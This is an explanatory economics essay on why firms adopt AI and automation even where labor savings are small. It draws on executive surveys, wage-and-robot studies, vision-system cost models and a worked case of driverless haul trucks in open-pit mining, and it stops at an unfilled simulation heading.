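# Why firms adopt AI where labor savings are small

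## What counts as a small labor saving, and what firms say they want from AI

Automation means giving a machine or program work that people used to do. Economists usually say that firms automate a task when a machine can do it for less than the workers cost. That explains much of the history of automation, but it fits some cases badly. Mining companies run driverless trucks, although a driver's pay is small compared with the value of the truck, the fuel and the ore. Trading firms automated decisions that a handful of people used to make. Shipowners install navigation software on vessels that must still carry a crew.

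Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that learns from data to predict, recognize, write or decide, has made it more common for firms to adopt technology that saves little labor. Most firms in rich countries now use some form of AI, and most of those report that it has not yet changed how many people they employ. Their reasons for buying it also matter outside economics, because they largely determine where a system is used and who bears the consequences when it goes wrong.

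### The adoption rule

A labor saving is the amount by which a technology lowers a firm's total cost of employing people. That cost includes wages, travel, training and replacing people who leave. The saving is net of any new staff the technology needs. If a firm lets ten clerks go and hires three engineers to look after the software, it saves the cost of ten clerks minus the cost of three engineers, which may be very little. The saving is relative to the payroll the firm would otherwise have had, so a growing firm that skips twenty planned hires has a labor saving even though nobody lost a job.

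Adoption is putting a technology into regular use, as distinct from testing it. A firm adopts when, over a year, it expects that

L + M + G > C + (s × H)

The terms are these:

- L is the labor saving.
- M is the value of extra machine hours, the hours a year in which a piece of equipment does productive work. An extra hour is worth what the firm earns from the output after paying for materials and energy. If the firm cannot sell the output, it is worth nothing.
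- G covers every other private gain, private in the sense that the adopting firm itself gets it. Faster decisions, better products, tighter control of staff, useful data and a higher share price all go here.
- C is the yearly cost of the system: the purchase price spread over its working life, plus licenses, installation and repairs. The staff who run it are already in L.
- H is the added harm, the deaths, injuries and other damage that the firm should expect the system to cause in a year beyond what would have happened without it, put into money.
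- s is the share of that harm, between zero and one, that the firm has to pay for through damages, fines or insurance premiums.

Some systems make work safer. For these systems, H is negative and the last term becomes a gain, though the firm receives only its share s of it. The system's safety payoff is the full reduction in expected harm.

A labor saving counts as small when it does not cover the cost of adopting AI by itself. This is different from wages being a small part of a firm's costs. Even if wages are only 5% of the budget, the savings on them might pay for a cheap program many times over.

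The firm's private return is the left side of the rule minus the right side. The social return is the gain to everyone affected, including the firm. It subtracts all of H and excludes any gain the firm took from someone else, such as a customer won from a rival. The two returns can have opposite signs.

Executives seldom write this sum out, and they have to guess at most of the terms. The rule is still useful because each explanation of why firms automate amounts to a claim that a particular term is large.

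A hypothetical printing company has one large press with a crew of six. A vendor offers it software that sets up the press between jobs and checks the sheets by camera, for $120,000 a year. The software would do the work of one crew member, who costs the company $70,000 a year in total, but it would require a part-time technician at $45,000. The labor saving is therefore $25,000 a year, far less than the price of the software. Even if the crew member cost twice as much, the saving would be only $95,000.

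But setting up now takes minutes, and the press gains 400 productive hours a year. The company has a backlog of orders and clears $300 an hour, so the extra hours are worth $120,000. Wasting less paper adds another $15,000. The left side comes to $160,000.

Some of the jobs are leaflets for medicine boxes. The camera occasionally misses a misprinted dose that a person would have caught, and the expected harm to patients is $60,000 a year. The company expects to pay a quarter of that, $15,000, because few patients will trace the mistake back to the printer. The right side is then $135,000, so the company buys the camera. Its private return is $25,000 a year, but the social return is a loss of $20,000, even if all the company's gains are real gains to society.

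Two changes would reverse the decision. Without the backlog, the extra hours would be worth nothing and the left side would drop to $40,000. If the company had to pay for all the harm, the right side would rise to $180,000.

### What executives report

Near the end of 2025, economists at Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond asked American executives about their firms' motives for adopting AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, report answers from 734 executives, mostly chief financial officers. The median firm had 118 employees. Just under 59% of the firms had spent money on AI in the previous year. Among the others, the most common reason for not doing so was that the technology was immature (42%), followed by untrained staff and data privacy (36% each).

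The executives whose firms had spent money rated nine motives from 0 (not at all important) to 4 (extremely important). Baslandze and colleagues' *Internet Appendix* (2026) gives the average scores:

| Motive for investing in AI | All firms | 500 or more employees | Fewer than 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving production efficiency | 2.88 | 2.93 | 2.84 |
| Improving labor productivity | 2.71 | 2.78 | 2.66 |
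| Enhancing decision-making and management | 2.71 | 2.74 | 2.69 |
| Reaching or serving customers better | 2.36 | 2.51 | 2.29 |
| Developing or improving products | 2.30 | 2.37 | 2.26 |
| Reducing labor costs | 2.01 | 2.30 | 1.86 |
| Developing workforce skills | 2.01 | 2.12 | 1.96 |
| Reducing non-labor costs | 1.80 | 2.00 | 1.71 |
| Upgrading physical or digital capital | 1.69 | 1.98 | 1.55 |

Cutting labor costs ranks in the lower half of the motives, but a score of 2 still means "moderately important". The gap between large and small firms is wider for this motive than for any other, though only slightly wider than for upgrading capital.

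The executives' forecasts follow the same order. Large firms expected AI to improve the speed or accuracy of their decisions by 3.1% in 2026 and to reduce their employment by 0.7%. Small firms expected a 3.3% improvement in decisions and a 0.08% rise in employment. These percentages are rough because the executives picked from bands such as "1 to 5%" and the researchers took the middle of each band. The decision figures are also more subjective, since a finance chief can count employees but has only an impression of how much decisions improve. Scaled up to the whole economy, the forecasts imply about 502,000 fewer jobs in 2026, less than 0.4% of the workforce, with most of the loss in finance and high-skill services.

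Spending figures from the same survey suggest that even small labor savings may be enough to justify AI adoption at these firms. The median small firm planned to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026 and the median large firm $258, mostly on subscriptions and services. Assuming an hour of work costs a firm $50, those amounts equal the cost of about five to seven hours of work. A system that saves each employee less than one working day a year would therefore cover its cost, provided the firm turns the spare hours into a smaller payroll or into work it can sell. For office software at this price, a labor saving too small for anyone to notice can still justify adoption. Adoption despite small labor savings is much harder to explain for systems that cost millions.

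Baslandze and colleagues also checked which motives go with larger gains from AI. They calculated each firm's implied gain in revenue per worker by subtracting the employment growth that the executive credited to AI from the revenue growth credited to AI. They then used a regression to estimate how much this gain differs between firms that do and do not stress a given motive, holding their other motives and broad sector constant. Firms that stressed new or better products expected a gain for 2026 about 1.2 percentage points larger than other firms did. The difference was 1.1 points for reaching customers and 0.4 points for cutting labor costs. The labor-cost estimate had a standard error of 0.5 points, so the true difference could easily be zero. The results for 2025 showed the same pattern at a smaller scale.

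I think these numbers are still consistent with firms buying AI to save labor.

The outcome in the regression is revenue per worker. A firm whose AI does nothing except let it manage with 1% fewer people can gain only about 1% on that measure, however much it wanted the saving. Firms that stressed labor costs did expect savings. In the appendix, their expected AI-driven change in employment for 2026 is about one percentage point below that of other firms. The result also depends on how firms are weighted. When the researchers weighted the sample to match the American mix of firms and gave more weight to big employers, the estimate for labor costs in 2026 rose to 2.2 points and became statistically significant, close to the 2.6 points for products. The estimate for reaching customers fell to about zero. Labor cost therefore looks minor at the typical firm but less so at the firms where most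 people work.

European firms give similar answers. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, used a European Central Bank (ECB) survey of around 6,000 firms in 12 countries. About 70% reported some use of AI, but only 7% called their use significant. The main motive was to improve business processes, while cutting personnel costs and supporting research were secondary. In the ECB study covered by Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026), only 15% of AI-using firms named lower labor costs among their motives. Those firms tended to hire less and lay off more than other AI users, which suggests that cutting labor costs was a real motive for them.

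*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports another international survey, which asked about results instead of motives. Executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia answered it between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI. More than 90% of the executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said it had not affected sales per employee. Over the next three years, they expected AI to lower employment by 0.7% on average and raise sales per employee by 1.4%. British firms that expected cuts thought about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people and the rest from departures.

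So AI was widely used while L was close to zero, as far as executives could tell. This could be because firms want something other than labor savings. It could equally be because they are paying now for labor savings they expect later, since the rule depends on expectations. Or AI may cost most firms so little that nobody has had to justify it.

### Evidence that deeper use does cut jobs

The best evidence against the "other than labor" reading comes from a far larger survey by the U.S. Census Bureau. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 117,000 responses from American businesses, collected from November 2025 onward. The response rate was around 10%, so the firms that answered may differ from those that did not. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, strategy, or information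 technology. Two-thirds used it only to help people with tasks, not to replace or create tasks. Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment.

In the regressions of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms that used AI across more functions or invested more in building it into their operations were more likely to report job cuts. Individual workers' use of AI for tasks such as writing and searching had no significant link to cuts once the researchers controlled for those two factors. Giving employees a chatbot apparently has little effect on payroll, but building AI into billing, purchasing and customer service may have a large one. These are correlations, though, and a firm already planning to shrink might reorganize around AI for that reason. Most firms still use AI in limited ways, so their current motives may be a poor guide to what they will want once it reaches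 further into their operations. A separate commercial survey by S&P Global found that the share of firms that had cut staff because of AI over the past year was five percentage points higher than the share that had added staff. In the previous edition, the two shares were about equal or slightly more firms had added staff.

Heavy users in Europe describe themselves quite differently. *What separates firms that use AI intensively from firms that don't?* (Chaloupka, Lalinský and Lopez-Garcia, 2026) reports that firms at an early stage often cite lower costs and smoother operations, whereas intensive users more often cite growth, research and new products. The two findings can both be true, since a firm may expand its research staff and shrink its back office in the same year. But the other finding is better evidence of whether L is large, because it rests on job cuts that firms report rather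 than on the reasons they give.

### Stated motives and later outcomes

The Census Bureau's 2019 Annual Business Survey is old enough to compare firms' stated motives for adopting AI with several years of results. It covered 2016 to 2018 and offered users of AI and four other technologies a fixed list of reasons: automating tasks performed by labor, upgrading outdated processes, improving quality or reliability, expanding the range of goods or services, adopting standards and accreditation, or some other reason. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) found that the firms that adopted AI to automate accounted for 55% of employment at AI-using firms.

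*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a 2026 paper by Highfill and Samuels, economists at the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles the national accounts, compares industries where a given motive for adopting AI was common with industries where it was rare. It uses official data on each industry's output, labor, capital and purchased inputs. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that the clearest link was for expanding the range of goods or services. Industries where this motive was more common later had relatively faster productivity growth. Where automating labor tasks was a common motive, labor's contribution to output growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount, but industries used more capital and bought fewer outside services.

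The data are too coarse to conclude from this that firms which set out to save labor failed to do so. Acemoglu and colleagues found that only 3.2% of American firms used AI in 2016 to 2018. These were mostly large firms, but they employed just 12.6% of workers, so even a substantial saving at those firms would be hard to see in figures for a whole industry. BEA's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* notes that early adopters may have reached some of their goals without the researchers being able to isolate the effect. Another paper by the same two economists, Highfill and Samuels's *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (2026), points toward labor savings. It found lower prices in industries that use AI more, and traced part of the difference to lower labor and materials costs.

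### Why stated motives are weak evidence

Productivity gains can include labor savings. The American finance chiefs ranked labor productivity far above labor costs, but their questionnaire described improving productivity as raising revenue or output per worker, which a firm can do by keeping output steady and employing fewer workers. Yotzov and colleagues collected forecasts in which executives expected sales per employee to rise by 1.4%, with output up about 0.8% and employment down 0.7%. Roughly half of the expected productivity gain therefore comes from employing fewer people.

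Executives who cite production efficiency, the top-ranked motive, may also be describing the same projects as those who cite labor costs. The questionnaire's examples of production efficiency included automating internal processes. Baslandze and colleagues found that firms that stressed this motive expected AI to lower their employment in 2026 by about 0.6 percentage points relative to other firms. These firms also expected routine clerical workers to make up a smaller share of their staff.

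Firms can also save labor without cutting headcount. In *AI, Output, and Employment*, Johnston and Makridis (2026) compared American industries and states with more and less exposure to AI, using records that cover nearly all employers. Output rose by 7% for each standard deviation of exposure. They found no significant change in employment in work that AI can do on its own, yet their results suggest that AI has lowered the share of income that goes to labor. If the firms would otherwise have hired people to produce the extra output, they saved labor, even if no executive thought of it that way.

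Small changes in survey wording greatly change what firms say they want from AI. Firms accounting for over half of employment among American AI users said they wanted to automate tasks performed by labor, while 15% of European AI users said they wanted to reduce labor costs. The two surveys also differ in year, country and weighting, so wording explains only part of the gap. The American question also overstates the labor motive, because a firm may automate a task to make it faster or more reliable and care little about the wages.

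Neither American questionnaire listed shifting blame, watching workers more closely, gathering data to sell, impressing investors or keeping up with rivals as reasons for adopting AI. An executive with such a motive would have had to write it in under "other", on a form that went to a central bank or the Census Bureau, and few people will volunteer that they bought a system so that someone else would take the blame. Following fashion is even harder to report, because people who do it usually believe they have better reasons. Still, there is some evidence that such motives exist. Chaloupka and colleagues found that firms were more likely to use AI intensively when they thought many of their peers were investing in it. This pattern came from a regression, not from the reasons firms gave.

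A last difficulty is that a firm may have several motives for adopting AI. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, argues that each use of AI has its own purpose. One company may run a chatbot to save on call handling, a pricing model to win customers and a research tool to find new materials, and a single rating for the whole company hides these differences. Of the 44 recent firm-level studies he reviewed, only four recorded what the AI was for. He adds that efficiency gains are the easiest to demonstrate, followed by sales and then new knowledge. In the adoption rule, L is the easiest item to measure and G the hardest, so a finance chief may have good figures for the least important part of the decision.

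Surveys can therefore show that most firms do not name labor cost as their main reason for adopting AI, and that most have seen little labor saving so far, but not which other term of the rule makes up the difference. Finding that out requires cases in which the costs, machines and rules are known in some detail.

### The rival explanations

Labor cost may still be the deciding reason, because the full saving is larger than wages alone suggest. Economists have directly tested whether higher wages lead to more automation. Where equipment is expensive, the gain may come from keeping a truck or a press working longer. In trading and lending, being first or answering fastest may be worth more than the salaries of the people replaced. Managers may want records of what workers do so they can check, pay or discipline them. A firm may also want to shift liability, arranging the work so that the blame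 or the cost of harm falls on a vendor, an operator or a customer, without reducing the harm itself. It may deploy a system partly for the data it produces, which can improve its products or be sold. Finally, a firm may adopt AI as a signal, to change what investors, customers or rivals believe about it, or in an arms race, where each rival must match the others' spending and all of them end up little better off.

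## The case that labor cost still decides

An employer pays considerably more than a worker's wage, which is usually what people have in mind when they call a labor saving small. In the United States, the total averages about 1.45 times the wage, a ratio that *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) takes from official statistics. The extra 45% covers costs such as health insurance, pensions and payroll taxes. It leaves out recruiting and training, travel and housing for workers at remote sites, and the output a firm loses while a post is empty.

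Suppose a remote gas plant always has one operator watching the control screens. Covering that position around the clock, with leave and training days, takes five people. Each earns a salary of $80,000, which comes to $116,000 at the American ratio of total compensation to wages. Flights and lodging add $25,000 per person. One operator in five quits each year, and finding and training a replacement costs $45,000, which adds another $9,000 per person. The position therefore costs $750,000 a year, more than nine times one operator's salary. Software at $400,000 a year costs far more than one salary but much less than the position. If someone still has to sit in the control room, though, the software saves almost nothing, and the technicians who maintain it also cost more than their wages.

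Low wages can understate what labor costs an employer, because low pay increases turnover, which is also expensive. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, estimates that after California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food employers to $20 an hour, each 1% rise in pay cut the rate at which workers left their jobs by 1.7% to 4.2%. The result implies that a 10% wage rise adds less than 10% to the full cost of labor, so estimates of how firms respond to wages may understate how they respond to total labor cost.

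### What firms do when wages rise

If labor cost decides whether firms automate, they should automate more when workers become more expensive. To test this, economists look for wage changes that the firms' own technology did not cause. Comparing rich countries with poor ones cannot isolate the effect of wages, because rich countries also have more capital and more engineers.

Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *Induced Automation Innovation*, asked whether equipment makers invent more automation when their customers' wages rise. They searched the text of European machinery patents for terms such as "robot" and "numerical control", identified the technology categories where these terms were common, and counted the patents that each of 3,236 firms had in those categories from 1997 to 2011. To estimate the wages that a firm's customers paid, they looked at where it had sought patents before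 1995, since firms pay for patents where they expect to sell. For a maker that had patented mostly in Germany and Italy, they used mostly German and Italian wages. The wage data covered 41 countries.

A 1% rise in low-skill wages in their customers' countries led equipment makers to file between 2% and 5% more automation patents. Their other machinery patents did not respond, which is evidence against a general boom in those countries as the explanation. After Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005, which economists credit with lowering labor costs, foreign equipment makers that depended more on the German market produced fewer automation patents.

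Firms can be motivated by labor costs without saying so. For example, the 2018 annual report of Siemens, the biggest innovator in the sample, discusses demand for factory automation without directly mentioning labor costs. It instead uses phrases such as "enhance efficiency" and "streamline production," which Hémous and colleagues call euphemisms.

Robot purchases also follow wages. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), a working paper by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, links American census data for 1992 to 2021 with records of robot imports. It estimates that a 10% higher minimum wage raises robot adoption by about 8% relative to the average rate. If 100 firms in 10,000 would have bought robots anyway, that means about eight more. The most convincing test compares manufacturers in neighboring counties on opposite sides of a state border, which share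 a local economy but not a minimum wage. The effect in that test is 8.4%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*.

*Labor costs and the adoption of robots in China* (Fan, Hu and Tang, 2021) makes the same kind of comparison between neighboring Chinese cities on either side of a provincial border. From 2008 to 2012, a 10% higher minimum wage raised a firm's probability of adopting robots by 0.11 percentage points, compared with an average probability of 0.19%. The relative effect is far larger than the American one, but it amounts to 11 extra adopters per 10,000 firms. From 2004 to 2007 the effect was negligible, possibly because Chinese wages were then so far below the cost of a robot that a 10% rise made no difference.

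Robots are very different from office software, but there is some evidence for information technology (IT) too. *Minimum Wage Hikes and Technology Adoption* compared American workplaces across state borders and found that large minimum wage increases raised IT budgets by about half a percent of earlier revenue. The average budget had been 2.3% of revenue, so this was an increase of more than a fifth. But IT budgets don't show whether the new systems replaced any workers.

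### Shortages that firms can see coming

A machine lasts for years, so its buyer has to care about future wages as well as current ones. The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, use a simple rule for a single task. A firm automates when

W / A > P

A machine is cheaper than a worker when its hourly rental price is less than the worker's hourly wage divided by the worker's output as a fraction of the machine's. If a welder earns $30 an hour and does half as much as a machine, the firm pays $60 for the welding a machine does in an hour, so a machine that rents for less than $60 an hour is cheaper. When a country has fewer middle-aged workers, who do most of the manual work in factories, wages rise and machines become cheaper than workers for more tasks.

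Acemoglu and Restrepo compared countries' stocks of industrial robots between 1993 and 2014 with the change in the ratio of workers over 56 to those aged 21 to 55. An increase of 10 percentage points in this ratio was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of 3 over the period. Aging alone explained about 35% of the differences between countries in robot adoption. Because migrants may move in response to technology, they also predicted aging from past birthrates and got very similar results.

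Current and future aging predicted robot adoption, but past aging did not. This fits firms buying robots ahead of a labor shortage, though they may instead be reacting to a shortage they already have, because countries that will age quickly over the next decade have often started already. Even so, an employer who expects to struggle to fill jobs in 2035 can sensibly buy a machine that today's wages don't justify.

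### Small savings and cheap systems

A tiny labor saving justifies adopting an AI system if it is cheap. The history of computer vision, software that interprets images, shows how much adoption depends on price.

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, identified 414 tasks in American businesses that computer vision might do, such as inspecting products for defects. They asked people familiar with the tasks how accurate a system would have to be. Then they estimated the cost of building, running and regularly retraining such a system over five years, and compared it with the pay for the same work. In one example, a bakery employs five bakers at $48,000 each. Checking ingredients takes about 6% of a baker's time, so a system that did all of it would save $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost.

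Svanberg and colleagues estimated that only 23% of the pay for vision tasks went to work that a firm could do more cheaply with its own system. When they assumed free data, free computing and minimal engineering, the figure rose only to 49%, because most firms have too little of any one task to justify a system. A company with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

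If the whole country shared a single system for each task, automation would already be cheaper than labor for tasks that account for 88% of the pay in vision work. Falling costs would take longer to have an effect. If costs halved every year, half of vision work would be worth automating by 2026, but if they fell by 10% a year, reaching that level would take until after 2042.

Li and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, updated the estimate in 2026 to include AI that does part of a task and leaves the rest to a person. Partial automation matters because each gain in accuracy costs more than the last. In their model, a small system for a yes-or-no visual judgment replaces about 80% of the human effort. Using four times the images, five times the training steps and a model twenty times the size raises that to only 91%. For firms that build their own systems, work that accounts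 for 10.8% of pay for vision tasks is worth automating, most of it partially. If the firms in an industry group share a system, the figure rises to 96.7%.

The 23% and 10.8% estimates come from different models, so the fall doesn't mean that automation became less attractive. The newer model takes its data and computing costs from the older paper. In both, the work worth automating with vision software is a small part of the wage bill. Even with one system for the entire economy, it accounts for less than 4% of American pay.

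Labor cost can still explain adoption where each firm's savings are small, because a vendor can sell one system to thousands of firms that wouldn't save enough to justify building their own, and charge each firm less than it saves. The bakery would never build a system to save $14,000 a year on food inspection, but it might rent one for $1,000. Much business AI now reaches firms this way. In the survey of American finance chiefs by Baslandze and colleagues, subscriptions, services and training made up 65% of AI spending at small firms and 54% at large ones.

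These cost models can't show that labor cost is the reason firms adopt AI, because they assume it. Both compare a system with a person who does the task equally well, and they leave out faster decisions, better products and longer operating hours. Svanberg and colleagues also tested a system worth twice as much as the worker it replaces, and the share worth automating rose only from 23% to 30%. But that test ties the extra value to the worker's pay. On expensive equipment, an extra hour of output can be worth many times the operator's wage, far more than the test allows for.

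### So-so automation

Firms will also switch to a machine that is barely cheaper than the person it replaces. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it displaces workers but hardly raises productivity. If a cashier costs $20 an hour and a machine that does the same work costs $19, the firm saves $1 an hour and the cashier loses the job. A $5 machine would displace the same cashier, but with the larger saving the firm could lower prices, sell more and create other jobs in the business.

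The Economics Observatory gives self-service checkouts as an example of automation with small gains. MIT Sloan quotes Acemoglu on another example, Tesla's attempt to fully automate its California assembly plant, which led to delays and malfunctions. The Tesla case is weak evidence that firms automate for small gains, since Elon Musk later admitted that the decision was a mistake. When a firm misjudges a technology, its decision to adopt reflects what it expected to gain and doesn't show how small a gain it would accept.

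Thin margins are more likely when workers earn a rent, meaning their job pays more than they could get elsewhere. If a worker earns $30 an hour and could earn $20 in another job, replacing that worker with a machine that costs $25 an hour saves the firm $5 an hour. The worker loses $10 an hour, so together they are $5 worse off. The firm's private return is positive but the social return is negative, even though the machine works perfectly and does no other harm.

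Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that firms tend to automate jobs that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere. Using American data from 1980 to 2016, they estimate that the loss of this extra pay, or rents, offset 60% to 90% of the productivity gains from automation. The exact range is uncertain because it depends on a model of the whole economy. If it is roughly right, firms can have strong reasons to save labor even when the productivity statistics barely move, and a hidden motive isn't needed to explain their decisions.

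Weak productivity gains do not show that a firm adopted AI to cut labor costs. A firm that bought AI to impress investors, or to have a threat to use in pay negotiations, could also displace workers without producing much more.

### What would count against it

A wage effect shows that labor cost matters to firms that were already close to adopting, but it does not show how much of the gain comes from labor. For example, a factory might consider a system that costs $1,000,000 a year, brings in $905,000 from extra machine hours, and saves $90,000 in labor. The factory would decline. If wages then rose by 10%, the labor saving would become $99,000 and the factory would buy the system. A border-county study would correctly count this as adoption caused by wages, although labor provides less than a tenth of the benefit.

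A firm can buy software solely to save labor and still not respond to a change in wages. An office that pays $10,000 for software that saves $200,000 of clerical work will buy it whether wages rise or not. The size of a wage effect therefore depends mostly on how many firms are nearly indifferent between buying and not buying.

Results about robots also may not carry over to AI. In the patent study, higher wages for college-educated workers reduced automation patents by about as much as higher low-skill wages increased them, presumably because those workers are needed to run the machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that aging had no effect on the adoption of computers. Much of today's AI does office work, including work that graduates do, so the older pattern might weaken or reverse. According to the University of Zurich's announcement of the patent study, its authors want more research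 on how high-skill wages affect AI.

The clearest evidence against the labor-cost view would be a firm adopting a system that costs more than all the workers it could ever replace. A fair comparison would have to count recruiting, travel and future wages as part of the cost of those workers.

Heavy adoption where wages are low would also count against the view that labor cost decides, and driverless trucks in low-wage countries are an obvious case to check. Such evidence needs careful reading, however, because wages in one country can affect adoption in another. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that rapidly aging countries develop and export more automation technology. A mine or factory in a poor country may be buying a machine that exists only because wages were high in Germany or Japan.

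Adoption without job cuts is weaker evidence against the labor-cost view, since a growing firm can save labor without dismissing anyone. Freeman, Liu and colleagues found in *Minimum Wages and the Rise of Firms' Robot Adoption in China* that higher minimum wages led firms to adopt robots. The adopting firms then employed more people, although the researchers estimate that one robot replaces about 15 workers. In Baslandze and colleagues' survey, half of the companies said that AI would replace no roles or responsibilities. That would be strong evidence against the labor-cost view only if AI also left their hiring per unit of output unchanged.

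## The case that machine hours decide: driverless trucks in mining

In an open-pit mine, excavators load broken rock into trucks, which carry the ore to a crusher and the waste to a dump. The largest trucks can carry 290 tonnes or more. Autonomous haulage replaces the drivers with software. Apart from fuel and wear, a parked truck costs its owner as much as a moving one, and a driver has to park it several times a day. If mines buy driverless trucks mainly to gain machine hours, they should buy them even where drivers are cheap, whereas if they buy them mainly to save on labor, they should do so mostly where drivers are expensive.

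### How a driverless truck works

Mine staff draw the roads, loading points and dumps on a digital map, and each truck follows a lane on it using satellite positioning. The mining company Rio Tinto, which began trials in Australia in 2008, directs its fleet through a central controller and supervisory software. Every truck constantly receives the position, speed and direction of the other vehicles. Radar, laser scanners and cameras detect obstacles (Price, Cornelius and colleagues, 2020, *Mine Planning and Selection of Autonomous Trucks*), and the truck brakes when something is in its way. Graders, water trucks and pickups on the same roads still have drivers. Screens in these vehicles show where the driverless trucks are about to go, and the vehicles broadcast their positions so that the driverless trucks keep clear.

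People supervise the trucks from a control room. In *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, a review funded by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023) quote a controller who said one person looked after about 25 trucks and a second person built the digital roads. The trucks can't detect a wet road, so staff have to set lower speeds after rain. Price and colleagues add that the roads must be about 15% wider to stop the trucks from reacting to roadside objects. They also report that a mine needs around a year to bring a converted fleet up to full use.

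### Where the extra hours come from

Mines usually schedule a truck with drivers for 5,000 to 6,000 of the year's 8,760 hours and a driverless truck for up to 7,000, according to the mining consultants Price and colleagues. Rio Tinto reported a smaller gain of about 700 hours per truck in 2017, and load-and-haul costs about 15% lower per unit.

Most of the gain comes from eliminating stops that only a person needs. In 2015, Andrew Harding, then head of Rio Tinto's iron ore business, estimated that driverless trucks outperformed trucks with drivers by 12%, mainly by eliminating breaks, absenteeism and shift changes (Business Insider, *Australian mining giant Rio Tinto is using these huge self-driving trucks*). A break can also stop a machine for much longer than the break itself. A manager quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick described drill operators who took an hour for lunch and traveled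 about half an hour each way to the canteen, leaving the drill idle for two hours. Drivers also travel at different speeds, which makes trucks bunch up and queue at the excavator.

Other savings come from smoother driving. Price and colleagues write that mines in the Pilbara, the iron ore region of Western Australia, budget 5,000 hours of use for a tire on a truck with drivers and could budget 7,500 on a driverless one. They also quote a former Rio Tinto executive who put the fuel saving at 13%. But the mine has to pay for a radio network, software licenses and more road grading, because driverless trucks need good roads.

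Published estimates of the total productivity gain range from 12% to about 30%, and nearly all of them come from companies that operate or sell the systems. Price and colleagues warn that faster haulage can shift the bottleneck to the processing plant, after which extra truck hours don't give the mine more to sell.

### How the gain splits between drivers and hours

In 2018, a commercial manager at the equipment maker Caterpillar, quoted by Price and colleagues, said that a truck with drivers needs about four and a half people and that driverless operations had just dropped below 0.8 people per truck. The first number is high because a truck that runs day and night needs several crews, as the gas plant's control room did. The second looks plausible. Keeping one controller and one road builder on duty around the clock for every 25 trucks takes about 0.36 people per truck, which leaves about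 0.44 for technicians and road crews.

Still, both numbers come from one remark by a seller. *Mine Planning Adaptations for the Integration of Autonomous Haulage Systems* (2026), a review of research on mine design, calls the reduction well documented but gives the same figures. Price and colleagues also cite a more cautious estimate, in which a mine cuts four posts and adds about one.

Suppose a large iron ore mine converts its fleet to driverless trucks. For each truck, it needs 3.7 fewer people and gains 700 hours, as in the published figures. This example also assumes that an operator costs $150,000 a year in pay, flights, lodging and training, that a truck with drivers runs 5,500 hours a year, and that owning a truck costs $700,000 a year before fuel and tires.

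If a shortage of trucks limits the mine's output, it can sell everything it hauls, and each extra truck hour earns $2,000 after fuel, digging, processing and shipping. If the processing plant is already full, hauling more ore earns nothing, but the mine can do the same work with a smaller fleet. Each driverless truck then replaces 1.13 trucks with drivers, so the mine needs 4.3 fewer people and 0.13 fewer trucks for each one it runs.

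| Yearly gain per driverless truck | Mine is short of trucks | Processing plant is full |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people | $555,000 | $641,000 |
| Extra hours or fewer trucks | $1,400,000 | $89,000 |
| Total | $1,955,000 | $730,000 |
| Share from people | 28% | 88% |

The same truck supports the machine-hours view in one mine and the labor view in the other.

The $1.4 million is also an upper limit, because a mine can get more truck hours in other ways. If it could freely buy trucks and hire crews, another 700 hours would cost about $175,000 before fuel and tires, nearly half of it for people. The extra hours from a driverless truck can't be worth more than that to such a mine. They are worth far more only when something prevents the mine from adding trucks, such as crowded roads, a long wait for delivery or a shortage of drivers. If the mine lacks drivers, the extra hours are valuable because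 labor is scarce, so the machine-hours explanation can't be separated from the labor one.

A more generous estimate of productivity changes the split only a little. Price and colleagues cite a study in which seven driverless trucks hauled as much as nine with drivers. If output is fixed and staffing and costs are as assumed above, the mine saves two trucks and about 35 people, and the people account for almost four-fifths of the money saved.

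The price of the system also matters. At $300,000 a year per truck, the saving on drivers would justify it in both mines. At $1 million, the labor saving alone would be too small, and only the mine that was short of trucks would buy. Price and colleagues list the parts of a system but not their prices, so it remains uncertain whether driverless trucks are a case of small labor savings.

### The argument that the gains exceed the wages

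Miller and Price (2016) defend the machine-hours view in *Autonomous Haul System Savings*. They used cost models that mining companies use for feasibility studies and contracts to calculate how much a mine could save by cutting truck operators alone. The big iron ore companies had reported far larger improvements than that. Miller and Price expect even these gains to look minor next to what is possible as trucks approach the maximum hours they can work in a year.

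Miller and Price also acknowledge that the fast-rising cost of operators may have started the move to driverless trucks. If so, the companies may have bought the trucks to save on drivers and found afterward that the machine hours were worth more.

They also compare driverless trucks with older ways of getting more from a fleet, including hot-seating, in which a second driver takes over so that the truck doesn't have to park for a break. Hot-seating lets a mine recover some of its lost hours by employing more people. For those hours, the relief driver's cost measures the gain from driverless trucks better than the value of the ore does.

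### A simulation of large and small trucks

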